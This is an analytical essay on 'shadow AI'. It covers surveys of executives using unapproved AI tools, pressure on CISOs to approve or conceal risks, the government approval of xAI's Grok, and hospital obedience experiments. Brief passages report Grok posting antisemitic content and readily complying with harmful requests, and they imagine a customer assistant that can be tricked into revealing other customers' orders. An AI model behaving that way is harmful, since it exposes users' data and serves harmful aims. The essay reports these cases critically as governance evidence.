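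The senior groups are also small, or of unstated size. For Nitro's 103 executives, the usual margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true gap with employees could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 points. Cybernews set quotas for age, gender and place of residence, but not for job level. If 50 of its 1,003 respondents were executives or senior managers, the 93% would represent 46 or 47 people. If Neon Cyber's sample included 20 vice presidents, its 70% would represent 14 people. TrustedTech is the exception, because it surveyed about 1,000 decision-makers. Its margin of error is roughly 3 points, so chance can't explain its 34-point gap.

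BlackFog's sample is large but may not be representative. In its survey, 86% of respondents used AI for work at least weekly. Over the same months, the polling company Gallup found that 26% of US employees used it a few times a week or more (Kemp, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*). Some of the difference is to be expected, because BlackFog polled only large organizations, while Gallup polled all kinds of employees, including shop assistants and factory workers. But Gallup also recruits its panel by random sampling (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*), whereas people generally volunteer for commercial online panels. People who volunteer for web surveys are unlikely to be typical in their use of software.

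Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a tool was "unapproved", and junior staff are worse placed to know. When Gallup asked US employees in August 2025 whether their organization had adopted AI, 26% of individual contributors didn't know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Someone who doesn't know whether their employer has adopted AI is unlikely to know which tools it has approved.

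TrustedTech's survey had the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that about 14% of respondents used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were approved. At the extreme, all of these respondents could be junior, with none of their tools approved and none of them counted in TrustedTech's 31% figure for junior staff. Since about half the sample were decision-makers, they would make up about 28% of junior staff. That would raise the junior figure to about 59%, not far below the leaders' 65%. The real effect is surely smaller, since some leaders were unsure too and some of the tools were approved. But part of the gap could come from leaders knowing the rules better.

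The leaders' figure could instead be too low. A technology chief who signs up for a chatbot may regard her own decision as approval, even if the policy requires a security review. She would then answer that she uses only approved tools.

### Correcting for how much each group uses AI

If a larger share of leaders than staff use AI at all, a larger share will also use unapproved AI, even if both groups are equally careful about the rules. Dividing the share of each group that uses unapproved tools by the share that uses any AI corrects for this.

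TrustedTech's figures of 65% for leaders and 31% for staff could differ mainly because more leaders use AI at all. If, for example, 90% of leaders and 45% of staff used AI at work (both rates are invented), 72% of the leaders who use AI (65 ÷ 90) would be using unapproved tools, compared with 69% of the staff who use it (31 ÷ 45). The gap among AI users would be 3 points instead of 34.

AI use differs by rank. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that 69% of leaders (managers of managers) used AI at work at least a few times a year, against 55% of managers and 40% of individual contributors. Adjusting TrustedTech's figures for these rates gives 94% of leaders who use AI and 78% of staff who do, which removes about half of the gap.

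However, the same method doesn't work for the C-suite. Dividing TrustedTech's 73% by Gallup's 69% gives 106%, which is impossible. TrustedTech's respondents must use AI more than the employees Gallup surveyed, so we can't safely use Gallup's rates to correct TrustedTech's. A better correction takes both numbers from the same sample, and three of the surveys allow something close to that.

Help Net Security reports that fewer people in TrustedTech's survey never used AI at work than the 14% who were unsure about approval. If non-users were 14% of the sample and all junior, they would make up 28% of the lower half, leaving 72% who used AI. Excluding non-users would therefore raise the staff figure from 31% to at most 43% (31 ÷ 72), leaving a gap of at least 22 points between leaders and staff who use AI. In Nitro's survey, none of the executives and 5% of employees said they never used AI,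 so excluding non-users raises the employees' figure only from 50% to 53%. Neon Cyber's *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser* covers only people who use AI at work, so non-users can't explain any difference it found.

| Where the rates of AI use come from | Leaders who use AI | Staff who use AI | Unapproved use among those leaders | Unapproved use among those staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, applied to TrustedTech | 90% | 45% | 72% | 69% |
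| Gallup, late 2025, applied to TrustedTech | 69% | 40% | 94% | 78% |
| TrustedTech's own sample, extreme case | 100% | 72% | 65% | 43% |
| Nitro's own sample | 100% | 95% | 68% | 53% |
| Neon Cyber's own sample | 100% | 100% | 70% | 14% |

So non-users account for only part of the gap in these surveys, and how often people use AI could account for more of it. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times a day has many more chances to use an unapproved one than someone who tries it once a month. In Nitro's survey, 77% of executives and 59% of employees used AI daily, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. The ratio for unapproved use was 1.4 to 1. If unapproved use rose in proportion to daily use, the difference in daily use would explain almost all of the gap.

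TrustedTech's gap is harder to explain by leaders' heavier use of AI. Its decision-makers were 2.1 times as likely as other employees to use unapproved tools. In February 2026, Gallup found that 67% of leaders and 46% of individual contributors used AI frequently in organizations that give their employees AI tools, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Heavier use on that scale would explain a good part of TrustedTech's gap, but not all of it. The ratio across the whole US workforce is closer to TrustedTech's, at 51% to 26% in the second quarter of 2026 (Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*), but it is a less fair comparison because it includes many individual contributors with little use for a chatbot, and TrustedTech's sample evidently contained few of them.

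Cyberhaven's *AI Adoption and Risk Report Q2 2025* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that leaders are the heaviest AI users. Cyberhaven sells software that tracks how data moves through a company, so it can draw on logged activity instead of relying on what people admit to. The report found that analysts, specialists and other mid-level employees used AI tools 3.5 times as much as managers, the next-highest group. This figure covers both approved and unapproved tools. If it compares total use, part of the difference may be that companies employ more analysts than managers. Company software would also miss AI use on an executive's private phone. Still, the finding suggests that leaders may overstate their use of a fashionable technology in surveys.

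Leaders probably use unapproved tools moderately more than staff who use AI about as often. Nitro's 15-point gap among AI users seems more believable than Neon Cyber's 56-point gap. Settling the question would require comparing leaders and staff with the same AI habits in the same companies, preferably using logs.

The uncorrected numbers matter more to a security team. If the finance chief uses a personal chatbot account every day because her job involves a lot of writing, the unpublished results she enters are just as exposed as they would be if she used it because she despised the policy. The correction helps show whether rank itself makes people less inclined to follow the rules.

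### Why leaders might do it more

Many explanations of shadow AI are general and barely address rank. A cause can explain a gap between leaders and staff only if it affects leaders more.

Leaders' heavier use of AI can explain the difference, even if they have no contempt for the rules. Gallup points out that leadership and management jobs are more often desk jobs, full of writing, planning and analysis, which common AI tools do well. A vice president with six reports to summarize by Monday will try more tools than a technician who spends the day repairing pumps.

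Yang argues that seniority also removes obstacles. A marketing manager can put a $39-a-month AI subscription on a credit card and connect it to her team's shared drive without asking the purchasing department, and the more senior she is, the less likely anyone is to question the expense. This fits Neon Cyber's results quite well, because the jump comes at about the level where people start to get budgets. But nobody in the survey was asked about spending authority, and many chatbots are free, so an intern can open an account as easily as a director.

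TrustedTech asked decision-makers why they used unapproved tools, and these were the five most common answers:

- They had limited access to employer-approved AI tools (29%).
- They found unapproved tools more efficient (28%).
- They worried that the organization would see how often they used AI, which could affect their career (24%).
- They were concerned that using AI more could raise doubts about their abilities (23%).
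- They were concerned about being monitored by their manager (23%).

The first two reasons concern poor approved tools. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees had approved tools at work, but only a third of those using them said the tools fully met their needs, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* and Pressat. Ordinary staff have these complaints too. Among all UK users of unapproved tools in TrustedTech's survey, 24% blamed limited access and 21% preferred the efficiency of other tools, as Lagonsin reports. The knowledge workers Okta surveyed most often said that it was easier to use their own accounts (80%) or that their team already did so (78%), while 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Poor tools would explain the gap between leaders and staff only if leaders had worse ones, and there's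 little sign of that. For example, Help Net Security notes that senior employees were more likely to have received structured training.

TrustedTech gives more weight to the fear of being watched. It argues that executives have a reputation for competence to protect and don't want every question to Copilot logged under their names. It also reports that 42% of decision-makers believe their employer monitors their AI use, against 23% of junior staff. Channel Insider says the same percentages were concerned about monitoring, but a person can expect monitoring and not mind it.

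The fear is probably real for some executives, but it seems a weak explanation of the gap. Among UK users of all ranks, 20% cited career worries and 19% cited doubts about their ability, nearly as many as among decision-makers. TrustedTech also found that 51% of decision-makers said their workplace celebrated and encouraged AI use, compared with 25% of junior employees, which suggests that junior staff have more reason to hide their use. An executive who opens a personal chatbot account on a company laptop can also still be monitored, as the alerts at CISA showed.

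Overconfidence is a better-supported explanation. Nearly 78% of decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey felt confident using AI tools in their role, compared with 43% of employees below them. UpGuard found that people who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly, apparently because they trusted their own judgment of the risk. In LeadDev's *Why your boss is the biggest AI risk* (2025), cybersecurity trainer Phil Chapman says that senior leaders assume they understand these risks because they're experienced decision-makers, but that AI governance is a technical field in which "seniority doesn't equal expertise". CalypsoAI's finding about executives and AI agents also supports this explanation. None of this proves that confidence causes the violations, since frequent AI use would also make people more confident.

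Competition may add to the pressure. Joe Peppard, a business professor at University College Dublin, told LeadDev that executives see their counterparts experimenting with AI and feel they can't be caught unprepared. Andy Nolan, a vice president at TrustedTech, similarly told Channel Insider that executives fear being left behind. Both are plausible guesses by people who deal with executives, but the surveys don't test them.

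The explanation that matters most for enforcement is that leaders expect little to happen to them if they break the rules. A developer at an American company with fewer than 100 staff told LeadDev that executives there bought their own subscriptions to tools such as Claude "in violation of the policy they themselves wrote". It's hard to imagine that they expected a reprimand, though this is a single anonymous account.

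TrustedTech's best evidence on this point is that 37% of decision-makers said they would keep using AI tools even if their workplace banned the tools and they faced disciplinary action, compared with 19% of employees below them. TrustedTech concludes that a ban would largely hold among junior employees and largely fail in the C-suite. The claim about the C-suite goes too far, since 63% of decision-makers did not say they would continue. In the UK, only 28% of senior decision-makers said they would continue, compared with 22% of all employees.

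Comparing how many people in each group would defy a ban can mislead, because employees who rarely use AI give up little by promising to obey. Among decision-makers, 37% would defy a ban and 65% already used unapproved tools, or 57 who would defy a ban for every 100 users. Among other employees, the figures were 19% and 31%, or 61 for every 100. These ratios are only a rough check, since the people who would defy a ban may not be the same people who already use unapproved tools. But they give no sign that leaders who use unapproved AI are more defiant than junior employees who do.

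A yes to that question also doesn't show what the person expects to happen. An executive might think that security staff wouldn't dare to report her, or she might expect a penalty and think the time saved was worth it. BlackFog came closer to asking about this. In its survey, 21% of respondents believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved tools as long as the work was done on time, but its announcement doesn't separate the executives' answers from the rest. Disciplinary records would be better evidence than either survey, because they would show whether companies treat a vice president and an analyst alike for the same upload.

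## Pressure on the staff who enforce the rules

Pressure is easy to confuse with ordinary disagreement. When the invented company's finance chief asks the CISO to allow her chatbot, she might tell him that the vendor deletes all text within a day, or that her team will miss a filing deadline without the tool. If he checks the facts and changes his mind, she has persuaded him and nothing has gone wrong. If he still refuses, she can ask the chief executive to accept the risk over his objection. If the chief executive agrees, the CISO is overruled, but the record shows who made the decision.

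Under pressure, the CISO still formally makes the decision but expects a refusal to hurt him. CISOs often get their funding from the finance chief, according to *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era*, a report by Splunk, a security software company that Cisco owns. The CISO can therefore work out what a refusal might do to his budget without anyone threatening him. He may even overestimate the risk and give in to a finance chief who would have accepted a no, and the rule would still go unenforced.

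One test of whether a senior leader's rank influenced an enforcer's decision is whether the enforcer would have given a junior analyst the same answer on the same facts. Outsiders can rarely tell from the file, so much of the evidence comes from asking staff whether they have felt pressured.

### What the surveys asked

TrendAI, the AI security business of the software company Trend Micro, commissioned the largest of these surveys, in which Sapio Research polled 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries. TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% had "felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns". About one in seven described those concerns as "extreme", which is roughly 530 people if the fraction refers to all respondents, or 350 if it refers only to those who felt pressured.

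It's also unclear who set the extreme concerns aside. The American announcement calls them "overridden", which suggests that somebody overruled the respondent. TrendAI's *Organisations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), the version with British spelling, describes the respondents themselves as "overriding" the concerns to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. A manager whose boss overrules her is in a very different position from one who sets aside her own doubts. The two versions also differ on some numbers, such as the share with only moderate confidence in their grasp of AI law (64% or 55%). Only 38% of the organizations had a comprehensive AI policy, so many of these approvers had no full set of rules to enforce.

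Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, reports in *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) that nearly all CISOs feel such pressure when a business deadline is at stake. Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* adds that 47% face it frequently. Censuswide polled 2,350 people in 14 countries between March 10 and 30, 2026, but these included developers and application security managers, and the announcement doesn't give the number of CISOs. The survey concerns flaws in an organization's own software more than the AI tools its staff may use, although AI now writes about half of the production code at the organizations surveyed.

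Splunk (2025) asked about something narrower and got a much lower figure. In June and July 2024, Oxford Economics polled 500 CISOs and other heads of security, plus 100 board members, in ten countries. Of the CISOs, 21% had felt pressure not to report a compliance issue, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their organization ignored compliance requirements. Neither figure is specific to AI. Saying they would blow the whistle is also much easier for CISOs than doing it, and many of them have probably never faced that situation.

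Results from Proofpoint, another security company, look more reassuring. In May 2026 Censuswide polled 1,600 CISOs at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, 100 in each of 16 countries. Proofpoint (2026) reports that 85% said they agreed with their boards on cybersecurity, but 77% said they faced excessive expectations. Cybersecurity Dive describes these expectations as excessive pressure from boards, although Proofpoint's figure doesn't show where they come from.

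A CISO can agree with the board and still face pressure from the executives who run the company day to day. The agreement figure also fell from 84% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, according to Proofpoint (2025), before rising to 85%. Relations between boards and CISOs around the world are unlikely to have collapsed and recovered in two years, so some of the movement is probably noise. One sign that enforcement survives is that 78% of the CISOs in Proofpoint's survey block or restrict their employees' use of generative AI.

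### Approving, delaying and concealing

Suppose the invented company is three days from launching an AI assistant for customers when a tester finds that anyone can trick it into revealing other people's orders. The marketing chief wants the launch to go ahead, and she could press the CISO to do any of the following:

- Approve the launch. This puts his name on a decision that somebody can later examine and reverse.
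- Delay the repair until next month. The finding stays on file, but customers are exposed in the meantime.
- Conceal the finding by leaving it out of his report to the board. The directors then have no chance to step in.

Concealment does the most damage because it hides the problem from the people who could correct the decision. It may also be illegal if the company has a duty to report the flaw. Nearly every CISO has probably been asked to delay a fix, and delay is often reasonable because no security team can fix everything at once. Checkmarx found that only 9% of organizations repair more than 90% of their vulnerabilities within 90 days.

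| Survey | Who answered | What they felt pressure to do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, published March 2026 | Business and IT decision-makers | Approve AI despite security concerns | 67% |
| Checkmarx, March 2026 | CISOs | Suppress or delay compliance-related security issues | 95% (47% frequently) |
| Splunk, June–July 2024 | CISOs and other heads of security | Not report a compliance issue | 21% |

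Much of the gap between 21% and 95% probably comes from differences in the acts each survey counted, shown in the third column. Checkmarx combined suppressing and delaying in one figure, so a CISO who was once asked whether something could wait until after a launch counts the same as one whose boss told him to suppress a finding. Splunk's figure covers only keeping quiet.

The pressure also has different sources. TrendAI blames competitors and internal demand, but competitors have no power over careers at the company. Accounts of the Checkmarx survey differ on who applies the pressure. Checkmarx's announcement refers to demands from "the executive floor", and Lagonsin (2026), in *Chief information security officers face pressure over flaws*, refers to senior management. Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* attributes the pressure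 to "other parts of the business", which could mean a product manager, whom a CISO can refuse far more safely than they can refuse a chief executive.

Many of TrendAI's respondents weren't security staff. IT Brief New Zealand's *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (2026) reports that 66% of business decision-makers in Australia had felt pressure to approve AI projects with potential security or compliance risks. In the Philippines, Context.ph's *Organizations push ahead with AI despite risks* puts the share at 72% of business leaders and 67% of IT leaders. With only 200 respondents there, the difference could easily be chance, but business leaders evidently feel pressure too. The finance chief herself would count toward TrendAI's overall 67% if her board wanted an AI project she had doubts about. So we can't treat that figure as the share of enforcers who face pressure from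 above.

Some of the gap may reflect a real increase since Splunk's mid-2024 survey. When Splunk polled 650 CISOs in the summer of 2025, 96% were responsible for AI governance, and Splunk described boards as mandating AI use across the business. The share who worried about their own liability for security incidents had risen from 56% to 78% in a year. That worry could lead a CISO to hide a problem or to refuse to hide one.

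These figures don't show how often the pressure works. Infosecurity Magazine presents pressure as the reason 75% of the organizations in Checkmarx's survey knowingly released vulnerable code, but respondents gave more varied explanations. Only 27% said the code went out to meet a deadline. Some 30% believed other safeguards reduced the risk enough, and 30% hoped nobody would discover the flaw. In addition, 27% hadn't detected the flaw until after release, which is hard to reconcile with releasing it knowingly.

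CISOs may also miss what happens among the staff below them. In Checkmarx's survey, more than a quarter of CISOs described AI coding at their organization as standardized and governed, compared with 12% of application security managers, who work closer to the code. If executives or product managers pressure those managers directly, a survey of CISOs won't capture it.

One in five is the best of these estimates of how many CISOs face pressure to keep a problem quiet, though it's more than two years old. Checkmarx's 47% is a better estimate of how many regularly face pressure over deadlines than its 95% figure.

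### Grok and the federal purchasing agency

The cases described here come from the US government, where emails and contracts tend to become public more easily than in a company. We can't judge from them how common such pressure is in business.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy software. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced a government version of its chatbot, Grok, and GSA seemed almost certain to approve it. But Grok had just posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that by mid-August the reseller Carahsoft no longer listed xAI's products for federal buyers, while OpenAI and Anthropic had signed deals with GSA. Two people told Wired they believed the posts had caused xAI's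 deal to fail. Musk had also fallen out publicly with President Trump, so the posts may not have been the only reason.

Under GSA's procedure, a safety team tested each family of models and a safety board then judged the results. In early August, Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, said the team still had to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 before taking them to the board.

Later that month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told his staff by email that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". The schedule is GSA's list of products that agencies may buy. Wired obtained the emails and took "WH" to mean the White House. Gruenbaum wanted all of xAI's earlier products restored. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* reports that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale in GSA's online marketplace about a week later.

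GSA maintains that it tested Grok properly. An agency official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that the safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the behavior from July, and looked for its cause. The chief data officer's office then concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced a governmentwide agreement with xAI that let an agency buy Grok 4 for 42 cents. The White House is entitled to tell a purchasing agency what it wants the agency to buy, and a listing doesn't oblige any agency to use the product.

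Whether this was pressure depends largely on when the tests finished. Whitman described them as incomplete in early August, and the official described a finished review in late September. The email and the listing fall between those dates. If the review was still under way, GSA had put Grok on sale before its reviewers reported, and they would have had to contradict the White House to find against it. The official mentioned a favorable conclusion only for Grok 4, although GSA had put Grok 3 on sale as well. The published emails show a senior official passing on an order about the result, which would make an honest finding against Grok more awkward to deliver, but they don't show any reviewer changing a finding.

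Objections continued after the agreement. Public Citizen (2025), an advocacy group, wanted the government to drop Grok. It cited testimony from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as an admission that Grok's reported behavior conflicted with the administration's executive order.

A GSA team studying AI told top officials in a report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok went along with harmful requests too readily when it ran without added safeguards. Futurism's *Dark Horse*, summarizing The Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the agency. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the September conclusion, because a model that is unsafe without safeguards can be acceptable with them.

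The staff who opposed Grok also won a partial victory. GSA runs a site called USAi, where federal employees can try out AI models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that GSA officials were told early in 2026 to put xAI's logo on the site. The logo went up, but Grok stayed off the site, largely because of safety concerns, the newspaper's unnamed sources said. The site did offer models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had put xAI's models through a comprehensive internal review and "followed established procedures".

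### Objections to Grok at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had earlier doubts about Grok. In November 2024 the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because officials thought xAI had not tried hard enough to attack its own model and fix the weaknesses it found. The review is classified, so these details come from the Journal's unnamed sources.

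In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent superiors memos describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson stepped down in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Later that month Axios reported that the Pentagon and xAI had agreed to use Grok in classified systems.

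The Pentagon had its own reasons to want xAI. The company agreed to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

This looks more like a disagreement the safety staff lost than like pressure. A memo to superiors is advice, which they may reject. In his public farewell, Johnson praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations", but he didn't publicly confirm the account of why he left. It would be pressure if his team had the power to block Grok and feared using it, but the memos alone don't show that.

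It is less clear what the Pentagon did about the objections. In March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had required xAI to fix the problems that the National Security Agency, GSA and Johnson had raised. She also asked whether it had put Grok through the testing that normally precedes a military purchase. She requested answers by March 30. The Pentagon has added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI site for staff (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

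### DOGE staff at Homeland Security

In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* reported, citing two people, that DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, which the department had not approved. The department denied that DOGE had pushed its employees toward any particular tool. If the two sources are right, DOGE bypassed the security staff and went directly to the users. An official would then have had to choose between the department's rules and a request from a team that Musk, the owner of xAI, had led and that had the president's backing.

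Reuters couldn't determine what data had gone into Grok. Five specialists in technology and government ethics said the arrangement could violate security and privacy laws if the data was sensitive. If it was, the officials who entered it would have broken the department's rule at the request of people whose names might not appear in the logs.

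## Why enforcement weakens when it points upward

Deterrence means keeping people from breaking a rule by threatening them with a penalty. In a simple model of it, a person compares what they would gain by breaking the rule with what they expect it to cost them:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × size of the penalty

Suppose a company runs the same data-loss software on every laptop, and the software catches 30% of uploads to banned chatbots. If it catches a marketing analyst, there is a 50% chance that the company punishes her, and the penalty would be $20,000 in lost pay. Her expected cost of an upload is 0.3 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $3,000. If the upload would save her $1,000 worth of work, she is better off obeying the ban.

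The chief executive could lose more, say $200,000, but the chance that anyone punishes him is only 1%, so his expected cost is 0.3 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $600. His time is also worth more, so assume he gains $5,000 from the upload. The table shows what would happen if the company bought perfect software, or if it kept the old software and made punishment more likely.

| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Penalty | Expected cost | Gain from the upload |
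|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30% | 50% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Chief executive | 30% | 1% | $200,000 | $600 | $5,000 |
| Chief executive, perfect detection | 100% | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Chief executive, likelier punishment | 30% | 10% | $200,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |

A 10% chance of punishment is enough to deter him, even though certain detection is not. At the starting figures, raising his chance of punishment by one percentage point adds as much to his expected cost as raising his chance of detection by 30. A bigger penalty could also deter him in theory, but at those same figures it would have to be nearly $1.7 million.

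Few people do this arithmetic, and those who do have to guess the odds. A chief executive may also obey because he agrees with the rule or fears a leak that ends up in the newspapers. Still, the model shows why a company can keep buying monitoring software and see little change in its senior leaders' behavior.

The chief executive is unlikely to be punished because several people would have to act first. When the analyst sets off an alert, perhaps the junior employee who sees it reports it 90% of the time, the CISO pursues 80% of those reports, and the analyst's manager penalizes her in 70% of those cases. Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of punishment. When the chief executive sets off an alert, the employee might report it 20% of the time, the CISO might take 20% of those reports to the board, and the board might act on 25% of them, which gives a 1% chance. These numbers are invented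 too, but there is real evidence, much of it from hospitals, on how often people challenge or report someone above them.

### Two experiments with nurses

In 1966 Charles Hofling and four colleagues published a test of whether nurses would follow a doctor's order that broke hospital rules. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and asked each to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg, and said that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

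The nurses had several reasons to refuse. None of them had met Dr Smith, the hospital didn't allow medication on a telephoned order, Astroten wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the limit. Even so, 21 of the 22 took the drug and set off toward the patient, where a hidden observer stopped them. (The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless.)

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed the dose was too high, and the others had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So perhaps ten or eleven nurses knowingly went along with an overdose, and that number is a fairer measure of deference than 21. All of them knew the order had come by telephone, but they said doctors gave such orders all the time and got annoyed when a nurse refused. An AI policy that half the office ignores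 would be similarly hard to enforce against a vice president.

Hofling's team also described the situation on paper to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This group isn't a proper control, since most were students and none was on the phone with an impatient doctor. Their answers are still a reason to be cautious about relying on what CISOs told Splunk when they said they would blow the whistle.

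In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses, and only 2 prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues.

Even with such small groups, chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 95% to 11%. The most likely reasons are that the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order without relying on the doctor's word, and a colleague who agrees that the dose is wrong makes her feel less alone in refusing. But Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. Hospitals may also have changed in those eleven years. In Britain, at least, *Whistle-blowing and duty of candour in the National Health Service* says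 nurses in the 1960s were expected to obey automatically and could be disciplined for questioning an instruction.

Staff who enforce AI rules may often be in the position of Hofling's nurses. An AI agent released last month is more like Astroten than Valium, because nobody has had time to learn what goes wrong with it. If the technology chief says it is safe, the CISO may have little experience on which to base an objection.

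### Later tests of deference

Deference to authority has persisted since the 1960s. In Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues' *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), 48 hospital teams practiced reviving an infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor walked in and ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half the teams followed the order. They were more likely to do so when the actor was more domineering, but the researchers did not assign his manner at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

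In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) had trainee anesthetists simulate the care of a patient who had refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. Most trainees complied when a supervisor ordered a transfusion anyway. Most also failed to question the order when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team beforehand. Telling staff that they can raise objections may therefore change their behavior less than an executive expects.

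In a Canadian experiment reported in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) put 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists, one at a time, in a room with an actor playing a senior doctor. The doctor repeatedly failed to get a breathing tube into a mannequin as its oxygen level dropped. According to the researchers, every student realized that the patient was in danger. Thirty-eight challenged the doctor directly, for instance by telling him to stop, but 21 never did.

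On average, those 21 read the oxygen level aloud five times, compared with three for the students who challenged the doctor, and they asked slightly more questions. They kept raising the problem, but in ways the doctor could ignore. The equivalent in an office might be a CISO who sends the technology chief a fourth polite email about an unapproved tool but never blocks it.

The doctor also had a line to use when students objected: "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". Some students then backed away from the bed, while others answered that the patient was their responsibility too. All 21 students who never challenged him had heard the line, but so had 28 of the 38 who did. A leader who signs a risk acceptance similarly offers to take responsibility for what happens if security staff go along with the decision.

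To study responsibility outside the laboratory, Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses. They asked about a recent time when the nurses had carried out or defied a doctor's order they thought could harm a patient. Nurses who had defied the doctor felt more personally responsible, according to a summary by JoVE, a publisher of science videos. But they may remember feeling responsible because they are proud of having refused.

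The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that people find it easier to defy authority when they have allies. His volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the highest voltage. Obedience depended on whether the experimenter seemed legitimate and whether other people in the room pressed the volunteer to disobey. Obedience in such experiments remains high. In a Polish version, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed every switch, though the scale stopped at 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum.

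### What employees fear

A junior employee can ignore an alert about the chief executive without being ordered to, by leaving it in the log. This is easier than carrying out a bad order and much harder to notice. Management researchers have studied this kind of silence since about 2000, when Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* used that term for the widespread withholding of information about problems.

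Morrison and Milliken's summary of their theory, *Sounds of Silence*, argues that people dislike criticism, that managers find it especially threatening from subordinates, and that many managers believe they know best. Managers brush off bad news or get irritated with whoever brings it. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, though they can overestimate the danger. If someone criticizes a plan and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may connect the two and keep quiet, even though nobody threatened them. Managers who hear no objections may assume that everyone agrees.

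Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each to find out what people were afraid of. They asked whether employees felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses, then asked about specific times when they had not, and why. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and checked how much they agreed on the sorting.

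Of the 40 employees, 34 recalled at least one important concern that they had felt unable to raise with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The topic they most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, mentioned by 37.5%, while 35% had kept quiet about how the organization worked. They mainly feared that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference ranked third among their reasons, according to an excerpt from Harvard Business Review in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015).

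One man who worked in information systems said that after he complained about some policies, "I was told to shut up and that I was becoming a troublemaker." He had since become a "yes man" because he couldn't afford to lose his job. Laws against retaliation address fear of dismissal like his, but they do much less for someone who worries that the finance chief will stop inviting him to meetings.

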